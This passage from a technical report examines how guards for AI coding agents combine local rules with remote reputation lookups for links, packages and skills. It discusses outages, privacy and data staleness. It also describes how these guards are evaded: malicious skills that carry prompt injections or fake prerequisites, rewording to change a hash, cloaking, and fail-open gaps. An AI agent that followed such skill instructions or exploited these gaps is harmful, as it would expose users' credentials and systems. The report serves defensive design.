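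The age rule and the reputation lookup complement each other. Let *A* be the age of a malicious release when the agent tries to install it, *T* the age at which the reputation service lists it, and *M* the minimum age:

- The lookup catches the release if *A* ≥ *T*.
- The age rule catches it if *A* < *M*.
- Both miss it only if *M* ≤ *A* < *T*.

For the lookalike package, *A* is two hours. With *M* set to seven days, the age rule blocks the installation even if nobody has reported the package. If the service took ten days to list it, the package would pass both checks when an agent installed it on the eighth day.

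The main objection is that waiting also delays useful updates. YUL addresses the opposite danger, that coding agents choose outdated versions with known security problems. A seven-day rule would delay security fixes by a week. A sensible compromise would be to ask the user when a new release fixes a known vulnerability, and otherwise to wait.

Malware can still be discovered if everyone waits to install a new release, because victims are not the only people who find it. Improving, a technology consultancy, points out that registry administrators and security researchers can examine the release during the waiting period.

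The age rule can also keep working when the reputation service is down, because the release date comes from the registry. If the registry is unreachable, the agent usually cannot download the package, although a package manager may still have an old copy on the machine.

### Checking plugins and skills by fingerprint

Agents also load **skills**, which are folders of instructions for a task, often with scripts. A malicious skill can steal data or give the agent harmful instructions. OpenClaw checks the skills on its ClawHub registry with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus programs (called engines) and keeps the results.

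ClawHub combines a reputation lookup with a remote model judge. It packs each skill into a ZIP file with fixed compression and timestamps, so that the same files always give the same hash, and looks up that hash on VirusTotal. If VirusTotal has no report, or none that includes a model's analysis, ClawHub uploads the whole skill. Code Insight, a tool that uses Google's Gemini model, then examines what the skill does. ClawHub approves a benign skill, puts a warning on a suspicious one and blocks downloads of a malicious one.

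The table lists four threats that VirusTotal uses as examples on the site of its 2026 service for agents.

| Sample | What analysts or Code Insight found | Engines that flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| Rankaj bot, a skill | Sends a file that can contain the agent's keys to an outside address | 21 of 76 |
| Better Polymarket, a skill | Downloads and runs an external script | 29 of 74 |
| Nx s1ngularity, a package | Collects secrets, partly by misusing AI tools on the machine | 32 of 74 |
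| Miasma, a setup script | Belongs to a campaign that runs code through coding agents' project settings | 26 of 75 |

Fewer than half the engines flagged each sample, so a guard that required a majority would have let all four through. For Rankaj bot, 45 engines found nothing and 10 could not process the file type. VirusTotal chose these examples because they are known threats, so they do not show how often it detects new ones. VirusTotal's documentation warns that a missing report, a pending analysis or zero detections does not guarantee safety.

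VirusTotal's service gives an agent tools for looking up hashes, web addresses, domains and IP addresses. The agent has to call these tools itself, so connecting it to VirusTotal does not by itself protect it. A VirusTotal blog post describes two community plugins that add automatic checks. VT-sentinel, for OpenClaw, scans files as they appear in the folders the agent uses and can quarantine known malware. hermes-virustotal, for the Hermes agent, hashes files and code that the agent writes and adds VirusTotal's findings to the text the model reads. By default it only advises, but users can turn on blocking for exact hashes that VirusTotal has already flagged.

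The free quota is 60 queries a minute and 1,000 a day, and repeated lookups count each time. A guard running at the maximum rate would use up its daily quota in under 17 minutes. After that, lookups would fail even though the network was working, and the guard should treat those results as unknown too.

Fingerprints work especially poorly on skills because the harmful part can be ordinary prose. OpenClaw acknowledges that a natural-language instruction will not trigger a virus signature, and that a carefully written prompt injection will not appear in a threat database. An attacker can also change a skill's hash by rewording it. Code Insight may recognise the new version, but only after somebody uploads the text.

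### How long a new threat stays unlisted

A lookup can't identify a new threat until someone finds it, a service analyses it and publishes a record, and the guard receives that record, with delays adding up at each stage.

The records come from many sources. VirusTotal combines its engines and Code Insight with files that users submit. There are also public collections such as OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages. OSV's *MAL-2026-4441* gives hashes for a package file called `openclaw-2026.5.16.tgz` and for individual files inside it, so that other services can recognise them. The source of this record is now in a folder named "withdrawn", which suggests that the collection's maintainers retracted it. A guard therefore needs to receive corrections as well as reports of new threats, or it will keep blocking a package after its record has been withdrawn.

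The delay in the last stage is the easiest to estimate. A Safe Browsing client can keep an empty response for up to 24 hours. ClawHub rescans its active skills once a day, so it may take about a day to detect a change in VirusTotal's assessment of one.

Few public measurements cover the earlier stages, even though they probably matter most. Google's *Overview* describes v5 as "near-real-time" but gives no average delay for phishing pages. It explains that periodically downloaded threat lists have become less effective as threats have grown in number and speed. The previous version allowed any address that was not on a downloaded list, so v5 instead checks every address that is not in the Global Cache. More frequent queries protect users sooner after Google lists a page, but they cannot shorten the time Google takes to find it.

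For packages, Improving defends the seven-day wait by saying that most malicious packages are caught and removed well within that time. StepSecurity describes compromised updates to well-known packages that exposed thousands of repositories before anyone detected them. Both accounts are consistent with detection taking hours or days. Neither gives the distribution of detection times that a guard's designer would need to calculate the best minimum age, so seven days is a rule of thumb from companies that sell or recommend such controls.

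A designer should therefore assume that very new pages and packages have no record yet. A guard can use release dates to treat new packages more carefully, but a Safe Browsing response does not include a site's age, so a guard that relies on it alone cannot do the same for new pages.

### Latency

A lookup also makes the agent wait. Local rules such as CARE's take less than a millisecond, while a remote query must travel to a server and back. Caches avoid most of these trips. According to Google's *How To Guides*, the local database used in real-time mode greatly reduces network calls.

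If *h* is the share of addresses the guard settles locally and *r* is the time a remote query takes, the average wait is about (1 − *h*) × *r*. For example, if the guard settled 90% of addresses locally and a query took 100 milliseconds, the average wait would be 10 milliseconds. The agent would still wait the full 100 milliseconds for each address that needed a query, and new or obscure addresses are the most likely to need one.

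Because Sage's layers run in parallel, the agent waits only for the slowest one. A package check may be slower than an address check because Sage has to get the package's hash from the registry before querying the reputation service. This delay matters less than it would for other actions, since downloading and installing a package takes time anyway. Every guard also needs a time limit for its checks and a policy for what happens when a check exceeds it.

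### What leaves the machine

Each lookup reveals something about what the user is doing, and the amount varies greatly with the design.

| Check | What the remote service receives |
|---|---|
| Safe Browsing, search by hash | 4-byte prefixes |
| Safe Browsing, search by address | The full address |
| Sage, web address | The full address, according to its current documentation |
| Sage, package | The name (sent to the registry) and the hash (sent to Gen Digital) |
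| VirusTotal, lookup by hash | The hash of the file |
| VirusTotal, submission | The file or address itself |

A 4-byte prefix has about 4.3 billion possible values. If there were a trillion variants of web addresses, about 230 would share each prefix, so one prefix does not identify a page. Several prefixes from the same address reveal more together, so Google's protocol lets clients send them in separate requests or mix in random ones.

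The server normally also receives the user's IP address. Clients can hide it with a relay run by another company, which receives the IP address but cannot read the request. 9to5Google reports that Chrome uses a relay run by Fastly.

Sage does not appear to offer similar protection. Its privacy policy states that it sends URLs extracted from tool calls to a reputation service, and Norton's FAQ, last modified in October 2026, agrees. Help Net Security says Sage sends hashes of addresses, but this probably repeats an earlier version of the project's own description. A modified copy of the project still has an introduction by Gen Digital (2026) with that wording, whereas Gen Digital's April introduction says "URLs and package hashes". Users should assume that Gen Digital receives the full address, which may include the name of an internal server or an access token.

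The privacy policy also qualifies the promise on Gen Digital's product page that commands never leave the machine. When Sage denies an action, it sends a report by default, which can include the shell command, web address or file path. The ClawHub audit of Gen Digital's plugin, which was based on reading the code, found that the plugin shortens these fields and hides the home directory's name but does not remove passwords or keys. If Sage denied a command because it contained a key, it could therefore send that key to Gen Digital. The uploads of skill folders that the audit warned about happen unless the user opts out, and they can include sensitive files.

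VirusTotal involves a sharper trade-off between privacy and detection. Looking up a hash does not upload the file, but VirusTotal shares anything a user submits with its community and partners. Both community plugins therefore treat file types differently. hermes-virustotal automatically submits compiled programs so that others can analyse possible new malware, but never submits scripts or text. ClawHub's *VT Sentinel* page lists "hash only" as the default for instruction files and "ask" for sensitive documents. These defaults are reasonable because an instruction file may contain private prompts, but they mean that the plugin can recognise a malicious instruction file only if someone else has already submitted an identical copy.

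Users can switch off Sage's address checks, file checks and detection reports separately. Gen Digital says that with all three off, Sage works fully offline with its local rules. The privacy policy lists no switch for the version check that Sage sends at the start of each session, so users who want no outgoing traffic can also block Sage's connections at the firewall.

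## Keeping remote knowledge on the machine

A local copy of remote threat data still works during an outage. However, complete records can be too large to send to every machine, and any copy starts to go out of date as soon as the download ends. Browser makers have faced both problems for years, so most of the evidence comes from browsers.

### Lists of shortened hashes

Google lets clients download its Safe Browsing threat lists. Each entry is the first 4 bytes of a SHA-256 hash, so a million entries take 4 MB instead of the 32 MB that full hashes would need. Google's *Local Database* explains that the server compresses the list further by sorting the 4-byte prefixes as numbers and sending the gaps between neighbours, which are smaller than the numbers. This would reduce the million-entry download to roughly 1.7 MB.

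Later updates contain only changes. The client deletes the entries at the positions the server gives, adds the new ones, and compares a checksum of the result with the server's. If the two differ, the copy is corrupt and the client downloads the whole list again. If an outage prevents that download, the guard should treat the results of checks against that list as unknown.

Shortening the hashes also causes accidental matches. A 4-byte prefix has 2³² possible values, so the chance that a harmless hash shares its prefix with one of a million entries is:

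1,000,000 / 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.00023

A guard checks an address in up to 30 variants, and each one could match by accident:

1 − (1 − 0.00023)³⁰ ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

The login address in the previous section had eight variants. A harmless address with that many variants has about a 0.19% chance of an accidental match, so an agent that fetched 1,000 such addresses would get about two accidental matches.

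### Confirming a match

A match on a shortened hash therefore only means the address might be dangerous. To find out, the client has to ask Google for the full hashes, as in the real-time mode. This query also picks up corrections Google has made since the last download.

If the second query fails, the procedure in Google's *Local List Mode* returns SAFE. A guard that followed it exactly would get almost no protection from its downloaded list while Google was unreachable, because only an unexpired full hash from an earlier response could still produce UNSAFE. The real-time mode falls back on the same procedure, so the phishing page (action B) could be on the downloaded list and still pass as safe.

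An unconfirmed match is still evidence that an address is on the list. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 addresses an agent fetches is on the list, and that each address has eight variants. Out of a million addresses, 100 would match because they are on the list and about 1,860 would match by accident. About 5% of the matches would be real, 500 times the rate among all addresses. The guard should record the result as unknown and ask the user, rather than ignore the match or treat it as a confirmed threat. This would add about two questions per 1,000 addresses.

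A vendor that builds its own list can avoid most of this uncertainty by storing longer prefixes. At 8 bytes each, a million entries take 8 MB before compression, and the chance of an accidental match across 30 variants falls to about 1 in 600 billion. The guard could then act on a match without a second query, although the entry might be out of date.

### Cached verdicts

A guard's cache of earlier lookups also works offline, but it only covers items the agent has requested before, so it cannot help with a phishing page the agent has never visited. However, Schanck (2025) reports in *Clubcards for the WebPKI* that when Firefox relied on remote services to check whether website certificates were still valid, cached responses settled 55% of the checks. An agent that keeps returning to the same documentation might also repeat many lookups.

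Safe Browsing clients delete a cached answer when it expires. During an outage, it would be better to keep expired warnings and treat expired clean results as unknown, because a page that was clean yesterday may be dangerous today. An expired warning may also be wrong, since the site's owner may have repaired the page, but it is enough reason to ask the user.

Verdicts on files last longer because a file with a given hash never changes. A malware verdict becomes outdated only if the service corrects a mistake, but a clean verdict can also become outdated when somebody discovers that the file is malicious.

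### How browsers moved from lookups to local data

Certificate revocation is the clearest precedent for replacing lookups with local data. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key and is issued by an organisation called a certificate authority. If someone steals the key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains that revocation does not change the certificate. It is recorded only in a list that the authority signs and publishes. A browser therefore has to look up revocations, as a guard has to look up known phishing pages.

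For years, browsers used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check with the issuing authority's server whether each certificate had been revoked. If they got no answer, they failed open and accepted the certificate. *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on Chrome engineer Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, explains why. Hotel Wi-Fi often blocks all traffic except its own login page, so a browser that required an answer could not have opened that page. A fault at one authority would also have made many websites unreachable.

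But an attacker who could intercept a connection to a website could usually block the revocation check as well. Langley compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The checks were also slow, taking a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second. They also revealed to the authority which sites each user visited.

This argument applies only partly to agent guards. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) makes an exception for signed programs and documents that arrive by email. Someone who can send an email usually cannot block the recipient's network traffic, so even a check that fails open makes the attack harder. Someone who publishes a lookalike package (action C) normally cannot block that traffic either. A lookup that fails open is therefore worth having, but it gives no protection if the attacker controls the network or the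 service is down.

Chrome replaced most online certificate revocation checks with a CRLSet, a list of selected revoked certificates that Google sends to browsers in advance. An attacker can still block the updates, but must keep blocking them from the moment of revocation, which is much harder than blocking one lookup.

CRLSets are incomplete. Google hoped to include only the revocations that mattered for security, but most authorities did not label those clearly. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, which describes the system Firefox now uses, recent CRLSets contain about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%. About half of all revocations give no reason, so nobody can reliably pick out the important ones. A guard's vendor could have the same difficulty if it tried to ship a list of only the worst threats.

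*CRLite* (Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, 2017) proposed sending every revocation to every browser in compressed form. Mozilla experimented with the idea for years, but the downloads were too large until it developed a more compact format. Mozilla switched CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and planned for Firefox 142 to stop using OCSP for domain-validated certificates, the most basic type, which verify only control of a domain.

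Certificate authorities have been closing their OCSP servers too. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit authority, turned its servers off on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only as lists. It did so mainly for privacy, but the servers also used considerable resources, handling about 340 billion requests a month at their peak (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). Google Trust Services postponed the end of its OCSP support to 1 May 2026 because some users needed more time (*October 2025*, 2025).

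### How CRLite compresses the data

CRLite uses **set filters**, compact structures that can test whether an item belongs to a set without storing the item itself. A single filter saves space by accepting some false matches. CRLite removes them with a second filter:

1. Mozilla's server collects the known certificates from public logs and the revoked ones from the authorities' lists.
2. It builds a first filter that matches every revoked certificate. If the filter uses *k* bits per revoked certificate, it also matches about 1 in 2ᵏ valid ones by accident.
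3. The server tests every known valid certificate against the first filter to find these accidental matches.
4. It builds a second filter that separates them from the revoked certificates.

Together, the two filters correctly classify every certificate they cover, as of when Mozilla built them. On 31 October 2024, there were 903 million live certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones. With *k* = 6, the first filter would use about 52 million bits and match about 14 million valid certificates by accident. The second would use about one bit for each of the 22.7 million certificates that matched the first, bringing the total to about 75 million bits, or 9.4 MB. Schanck reduced the actual file to 7.0 MB by encoding each authority's certificates separately, because some authorities revoke far more often than others.

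Firefox now downloads a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and smaller updates every 12 hours, an average of 300 kB a day. The authorities' original lists total about 300 MB. Schanck also estimated how the download would change with the update interval, assuming a larger snapshot of 7.72 MB:

| Time between updates | Time between snapshots | Download per user per day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 20 days | 493 kB |
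| 12 hours | 45 days | 279 kB |
| 24 hours | 90 days | 193 kB |
| 48 hours | 180 days | 150 kB |

Updating every 6 hours instead of every 48 uses only 343 kB more a day. For a guard on an ordinary computer with data of similar size, saving that much bandwidth would be a poor reason to let its data get two days old.

Local checks are also fast, taking about 10 microseconds per downloaded file, while an OCSP request typically delayed a connection by 100 milliseconds. As the share of checks using CRLite rose from 0% to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

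CRLite also separates clean results from missing data. A query can return "member" (revoked), "non-member" (not revoked), "not in universe" (outside the set of certificates the filter was built from) or "no data". The last two mean that the certificate's status is unknown. In Mozilla's tests with Firefox Nightly, an early-release version of the browser, CRLite handled about 93% of revocation checks. Another 5% involved certificates outside the downloaded data, and 2% came from users who had downloaded none.

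The same method could work for packages, since a public registry can supply a full list of its releases. If the vendor built the filters yesterday, the two-hour-old lookalike package would be "not in universe", so the guard would not treat it as clean. The method works less well for web addresses because nobody has a complete list of them, so the vendor cannot find every accidental match in step 3 and some would remain.

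### Lockfiles and package mirrors

For packages, a guard can also rely on a local record of what people have already accepted. A **lockfile** records the exact version of every package a software project uses, usually with its hash. When the agent reinstalls the project's packages, the package manager can compare each file's hash with the recorded one and refuse a file that differs. npm's `npm ci` command installs only what the lockfile contains. A guard could allow that command while the reputation service is down and treat requests for new packages more cautiously.

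A **package mirror** is a server that keeps copies of packages, often inside a company's own network. If the mirror holds only approved packages and the agent cannot install from anywhere else, the agent cannot install the lookalike package even when the reputation service is down. A mirror on the agent's machine would also work in a total network outage. But some mirrors automatically copy whatever the public registry offers, whether or not anyone has approved it.

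A matching hash proves that the file is unchanged, not that it is safe. If somebody accepted a malicious version of a package, the lockfile will keep reproducing it. An agent can also edit the lockfile, so the guard should compare it with the last one a person approved and treat any later additions as new packages.

### How quickly a local copy ages

Suppose a local copy contained every live phishing page when the guard last updated it, *t* hours ago. It still covers the pages that have survived since then, but none of the pages that have appeared in the meantime. If new pages appear at a steady rate, the share of current pages it covers is:

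C(*t*) = (1/*m*) × ∫ₜ^∞ S(*x*) d*x*

Here *m* is the average lifetime of a page, and S(*x*) is the share of pages that last longer than *x* hours. The integral counts the live pages that are more than *t* hours old, which are the ones in the copy. If every page had the same chance of disappearing in each hour, the formula would simplify to C(*t*) = e^(−*t*/*m*).

*7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured how long phishing pages last by revisiting 286,237 reported addresses every 30 minutes. Pages lasted 54.04 hours on average after being reported, but the median was only 5.46 hours. The simple formula does not fit these results, because it assumes a constant chance of disappearing, which would put the median at about 37 hours.

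Two groups of pages fit much better. If 68% of pages last 4.3 hours on average and 32% last 159 hours, the combined average, median and spread roughly match those that Lee and colleagues report. The coverage is then:

C(*t*) = 0.054 × e^(−*t*/4.3) + 0.946 × e^(−*t*/159)

Short-lived pages are most of the pages that ever appear, but they vanish so fast that they make up only about 5% of the pages online at any moment. An old copy therefore keeps much of its coverage of live pages.

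However, a page can stay online long after the attack has ended. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study of pages imitating PayPal, in which an average of about 21 hours passed between the first and last victims' visits. The last column of the table uses the simple formula with *m* = 21 to estimate coverage of pages still attracting victims.

| Time since last update | Share of live pages covered | Share of pages still attracting victims covered |
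|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 95% |
| 6 hours | 92% | 75% |
| 12 hours | 88% | 56% |
| 24 hours | 81% | 32% |
| 3 days | 60% | 3% |
| 7 days | 33% | Less than 1% |

The last column is probably more relevant if the agent opens links from new messages, while the middle column better fits an agent that finds old links in documents and search results. In both cases, a copy a few hours old is still useful, but a week-old copy misses most current threats.

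Both columns are optimistic because no list is complete when the guard downloads it. Lee and colleagues found only 18.4% of their phishing addresses on Google's lists, and most of those appeared there only after the page had gone offline. A copy that covered 18.4% of live pages when downloaded would cover about 15% a day later. Improving the original list could therefore matter more than updating the copy every hour instead of every day.

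Lifetimes also vary between samples. Half the pages imitating the US Postal Service were gone within 1.76 hours, compared with 8.68 hours for Facebook. TechRadar's *One-third of phishing pages only stay active for a day* describes a 2021 study by the security company Kaspersky in which half of 5,307 pages took 94 hours to disappear. A guard should therefore store the time of each list's last successful update and treat these percentages as rough estimates.

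### Why lists of good items age more slowly

Lists of good items usually change less often than lists of bad ones. Browsers, for example, come with a list of trusted certificate authorities. Schanck notes that this list takes up only a few megabytes and changes so rarely that it can arrive with ordinary software updates. The lists of revoked certificates, by contrast, gain tens of thousands of entries a day.

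An out-of-date list of bad items causes false negatives, because the guard treats new threats missing from it as clean, while an out-of-date list of approved packages causes false positives, because the guard asks unnecessary questions about new harmless ones. The lookalike package would be missing from both lists, so a guard using the list of bad items would let it through and one using the list of approved packages would stop it.

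A list of approved items can cause false negatives if something on it becomes dangerous. This is more likely when the list identifies items by name rather than by hash, because an attacker can take over an approved website or publish a new version of an approved package, but cannot change a file without changing its hash. Approvals of websites and package names should therefore expire, while approvals of file hashes can last until someone discovers a problem with the file.

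Lists of good items also need longer hashes than lists of bad items, because an accidental match can let a threat through rather than just cause an extra query or question. This is probably why Google's Global Cache of likely harmless sites uses full 32-byte hashes. If it held a million 4-byte prefixes, up to 0.7% of phishing addresses would match it by accident and skip the real-time check.

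## Which dangerous actions each method can and cannot catch

Which method can catch a dangerous action depends mostly on whether the evidence is in the text of the action, in knowledge from outside it, or in neither.

| Danger | Where the evidence is | Local rules | Reputation lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive command | Text of the action | Catch it if a rule covers the command | Cannot catch it |
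| Exposed credential | Text of the command or file | Catch known key formats and locations | Cannot catch it |
| Malicious link | Outside knowledge | Catch only addresses that look odd | Catches it if the address is on record |
| Malicious or misspelt package | Outside knowledge | Catch little without a list of package names | Catches it through its age, name or hash |
| Malicious plugin | Sometimes the text or outside knowledge, often neither | Catch openly dangerous code | Catches known malware |
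| Upload of data to a reputable host | Neither, unless the data is recognisably secret | Catch it only if they recognise the file or its contents | Cannot catch it, because the host has a clean record |
| Chain of individually harmless steps | Neither, for any single step | Catch it only if the guard keeps a history | Cannot catch it |

A guard can keep some outside knowledge on the machine, such as a list of popular package names for finding misspellings offline.

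Socket's *agent-guards* page describes a small open-source toolkit for agents, and the toolkit's checks divide in much the same way. It can scan for secrets, injected instructions and dangerous code, and examine the structure of a web address, while offline. It needs the network to check a package's existence, age and vulnerabilities, or a domain's age and reputation. Its password lookup shows only whether a password has appeared in a data breach, not whether the agent is about to leak it.

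### The five example actions

Local rules catch the deletion of the home directory (A), but a lookup cannot. The command contains no web address or package name to look up, and the program that deletes the files is a normal part of the operating system, so looking up its hash would correctly show that it is legitimate.

Remote checks catch the phishing page (B) through its record and the lookalike package (C) through its age and name. In a demonstration by Gen Digital, an agent tries to fetch a well-known test file for malware scanners. Sage blocks the fetch and reports that the verdict came from its address check.

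The upload of credentials (D) can get past both methods if the credentials are in an ordinary project file. A guard cannot solve this by treating every outgoing transfer as suspicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from the ClawHub registry. One scanner flagged possible data exfiltration (sending data out without permission) in 2.9% of the skills the registry rated clean and 3.9% of those it rated suspicious. The rates are so close because many useful skills send data somewhere, such as one that summarises email and posts the summary to a chat channel.

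Neither method flags the test run (E), so the guard allows it. But the command does not show what the tests do. It would look the same if the agent had earlier written an instruction to delete files into one of them. The guard would have to catch that instruction when the agent wrote it to the file.

### What text matching cannot settle

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents an open-source guard with 170 local rules and describes several limits of this approach. For example, text matching cannot follow data while a program runs. Yang gives the example of an upload command that sends whatever another program passes to it. The command's text is the same whether that data is a public report or a file of passwords. Yang labelled this case as needing human review, but AgentTrust allowed it and rated the risk as low.

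The code scanner in agent-guards has the same limit. It uses 31 regular expressions and does not trace where a value comes from, so it cannot determine what a variable will contain when the code runs.

AgentTrust also allowed packages with misspelt names to be installed in three test cases. The name alone doesn't show whether a package is the right one, because that depends on which packages exist and which of them people normally use. Yang concludes that a guard needs an external database of package names to settle such cases. AgentTrust lets users connect one but does not include one.

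The rules also cover only what somebody has thought to include. Yang expects them to miss operations in specialised programs, new cloud services and new package managers. By default, AgentTrust allows an action if it matches no rule and shows no risk pattern, so it can allow a dangerous action that the rules don't cover. Users can change this default so that a person reviews unmatched actions, but this causes more interruptions.

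More rules would help with unfamiliar programs, but not with data that appears only at run time or with names that must be looked up in a database. Those two problems account for five of the nine wrong verdicts that Yang analysed. In the other four, the evidence was in the text, but the commands were hidden under several layers of disguise that AgentTrust could not fully decode.

### What reputation lookups miss

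New threats are the most obvious gap. *ReDence* (2026), a paper on detecting online scams, compares four protection services on the same scam websites.

| Service | Share of sites covered at first | Share covered after seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 46.1% |
| Google Safe Browsing | 16.3% | 33.0% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 38.4% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 15.2% | 31.3% |

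Each service still missed more than half the sites after a week. The researchers had reported the sites to the services, which confirmed in 412 cases that the reports had helped them identify a threat, so coverage may grow more slowly for sites that nobody reports. These were scam sites of many kinds, and results for ordinary phishing pages could differ.

A malicious package can stay unlisted for much longer. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on malicious Python packages, describes one that stole Amazon cloud credentials. It was on PyPI from March 2021 until researchers discovered it in November 2024, and people downloaded it 37,100 times. A seven-day waiting period would have protected users only during the first week.

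A package's good reputation can also become misleading. In December 2024, attackers added cryptocurrency-mining code to the official `ultralytics` package, which many people use to detect objects in images.

Targeted threats are hard for a reputation service to find because somebody has to report them or a scanner has to encounter them. A phishing page made for one company's agent may never be reported or scanned. Some phishing pages also show harmless content to scanners, a technique called cloaking.

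*PhishLumos* (2025) presents a system that starts from one phishing address and searches for others in the same campaign. It found 77,391 new addresses. At least one of 90 security engines later flagged 80.5% of them. Some of the addresses that no engine flagged may have been harmless, although a check against popular websites found no false positives. A guard that consults a single reputation service would probably miss more than the 90 engines missed together.

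Attackers can also put malicious content on reputable hosts. *PhiShark2026* (2026) includes phishing pages on free hosting platforms, along with harmless pages from similar platforms for comparison. A reputation service cannot list a whole platform without blocking its legitimate users, so it has to find and list each phishing page. The researchers screened their harmless pages with two services, but warn that new, uncatalogued or misclassified pages could have passed both.

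### Malicious plugins and chains of steps

How well a lookup catches malicious plugins depends on the kind of threat. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills, a type of plugin, and 4,000 harmless ones. VirusTotal caught only 21.6% of the malicious skills, though it flagged just four harmless ones. It caught 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills that the researchers had collected from public sources.

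The difference comes mainly from one kind of attack. Of the 703 skills, 609 delivered malware, usually by telling the agent to install a fake prerequisite. Two accounts had published 81% of the whole collection. VirusTotal caught 605 of those 609 malware skills but only 13 of the other 94. The table compares VirusTotal with a scanner from Sentry that combines rules with a remote language model.

| What the skill does | Number of skills | Caught by VirusTotal | Caught by Sentry's scanner |
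|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers malware | 609 | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Steals credentials | 33 | 9.1% | 81.8% |
| Sends out data | 18 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Gains extra privileges | 15 | 6.7% | 100.0% |

According to Guo and colleagues, the harm in a skill usually lies in how its actions relate to its advertised task. Reading an access key is normal for a skill that logs in to a service, but not for one that formats text. VirusTotal has no record of that relationship, and a fixed pattern cannot assess it. A language model can, but it wrongly flags more harmless skills. With its language model, Sentry's scanner caught 98.4% of the malicious skills in the benchmark and wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless ones. Its rules alone caught 28.7% of the malicious skills.

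Other studies of static scanning, which examines files without running them, had similar results. In *AgentTrap* (2026), a test of how agents handle malicious skills, the best third-party static scanner flagged 50 of 91 malicious tasks. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a search for malicious skills in public registries, began with 4,287 suspicious candidates. The researchers ran them and found warning signs in 762, but confirmed only 157 as malicious. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security testing programs.

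Guo and colleagues tested scanning a skill's code and instructions separately and then combining the results. The pairs of scanners that caught nearly every malicious skill also flagged most of the harmless ones.

Chains of steps raise a similar difficulty. AgentTrust keeps a history of each session and checks it for seven dangerous sequences, such as reading a secret, encoding it and sending it to an outside address. Its tests evaluated each action separately, so they do not show how well it detects these sequences. A matching sequence is also not proof of an attack.

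To decide whether an action is dangerous, the guard needs to know what the user wanted. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a model to judge agents' actions and instructs it not to treat sensitive tools or domains as automatically unsafe. The model considers whether a step stays within what the user authorised and whether it advances a harmful plan. Reputation services and rules such as CARE's do not receive the user's request.

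### An invented example with and without the network

This example uses invented numbers to show what a guard loses in an outage. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions: 50 commands, 30 malicious links and 20 malicious packages. The guard uses the strictest result from its checks, so an action gets through only if every working check misses it. Suppose also that the two methods' misses are independent, so a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely.

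| Type of action | Number | Local rules miss | Lookups miss | Get through online | Get through in a partial outage | Get through in a total outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 50 | 5% | 100% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Links | 30 | 90% | 10% | 2.7 | 27 | 0 |
| Packages | 20 | 95% | 20% | 3.8 | 19 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | | **9** | **48.5** | **2.5** |

For example, 30 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 2.7 links get through online. In a partial outage the lookups fail, so 30 × 0.90 = 27 get through. In a total outage the agent cannot fetch links or packages, so only the commands can still get through.

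The partial outage is much more dangerous than the total one because the guard loses its main protection against harmful links and packages while the agent can still reach them. The same number of dangerous commands get through in all three cases, because lookups never caught any.

Local rules alone let 48.5 actions through and lookups alone would let 57 through, but together they let only 9 through, mostly because each method catches dangers that the other misses. Actions that both miss, such as some credential uploads, would raise the online and partial-outage totals by the same amount.

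### Testing the assumptions

The number of dangerous actions that get through depends heavily on the mix. With 90 commands, 6 links and 4 packages, 5.8 would get through online and 13.7 in a partial outage. With 10 commands, 54 links and 36 packages, the totals would be 12.2 and 83.3. A partial outage therefore weakens protection much less for an agent that mostly edits local files than for one that browses the web and installs software.

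The table's miss rates are probably too low. CARE's rules missed about 24% of dangerous commands in their main test, compared with the 5% assumed in the table. At that rate, each total would rise by 9.5. Lookups can also miss far more than 10% of new dangerous links. If they missed 80%, close to the best first result in *ReDence*, 27.9 actions would get through online. The partial-outage total would still be 48.5, so the outage would add less harm, because the lookups would have caught fewer actions anyway.

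The example also treats every network check on a package as lost in a partial outage. If the guard can still reach the registry, it can check a package's age and name. If those checks alone caught as many packages as all the lookups did, 3.8 packages would get through instead of 19, and the total would fall from 48.5 to 33.3.

**Correlated misses** matter less here than one might expect. Misses are correlated if the threats that get past one method are also more likely to get past the other, perhaps because both rely on the same published reports. If local rules miss a share *l* of some type of threat and lookups miss a share *r*, the share that both miss has fixed limits:

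max(0, *l* + *r* − 1) ≤ share that both miss ≤ min(*l*, *r*)

In the example, this gives between 0 and 3 links, between 3 and 4 packages, and exactly 2.5 commands, so the online total must be between 5.5 and 9.5, whatever the correlation. The range is narrow because local rules miss nearly all the links and packages. The totals for the two outages do not depend on the correlation, since only one method is working in each.

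Correlation between the two methods' misses would matter more if both were good at catching the same threats. If each missed 20% of those threats, 4% would get past both if the misses were independent, and 20% if they were fully correlated.

Koc and colleagues report that ClawHub's automated review rated 206 skills as malicious. VirusTotal missed 56 of them, and a scanner based on fixed patterns missed 180. Both missed 52, close to the roughly 49 expected if the misses were independent. But the reviewer, a language model, received the scanners' results before deciding, so it was probably less likely to identify a malicious skill that neither scanner had flagged. The real overlap could therefore be larger.

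**Cached packages** can be installed without a connection, so a total outage may not make every malicious package unavailable. Malicious code in a cached package can also delete files offline. If 5 of the 20 malicious packages were already on the machine, local rules would miss 4.75 of them, raising the total missed from 2.5 to 7.25. The two-hour-old lookalike is unlikely to be cached unless somebody installed it during those two hours. An older malicious package could be, especially if someone downloaded it before a service listed it.

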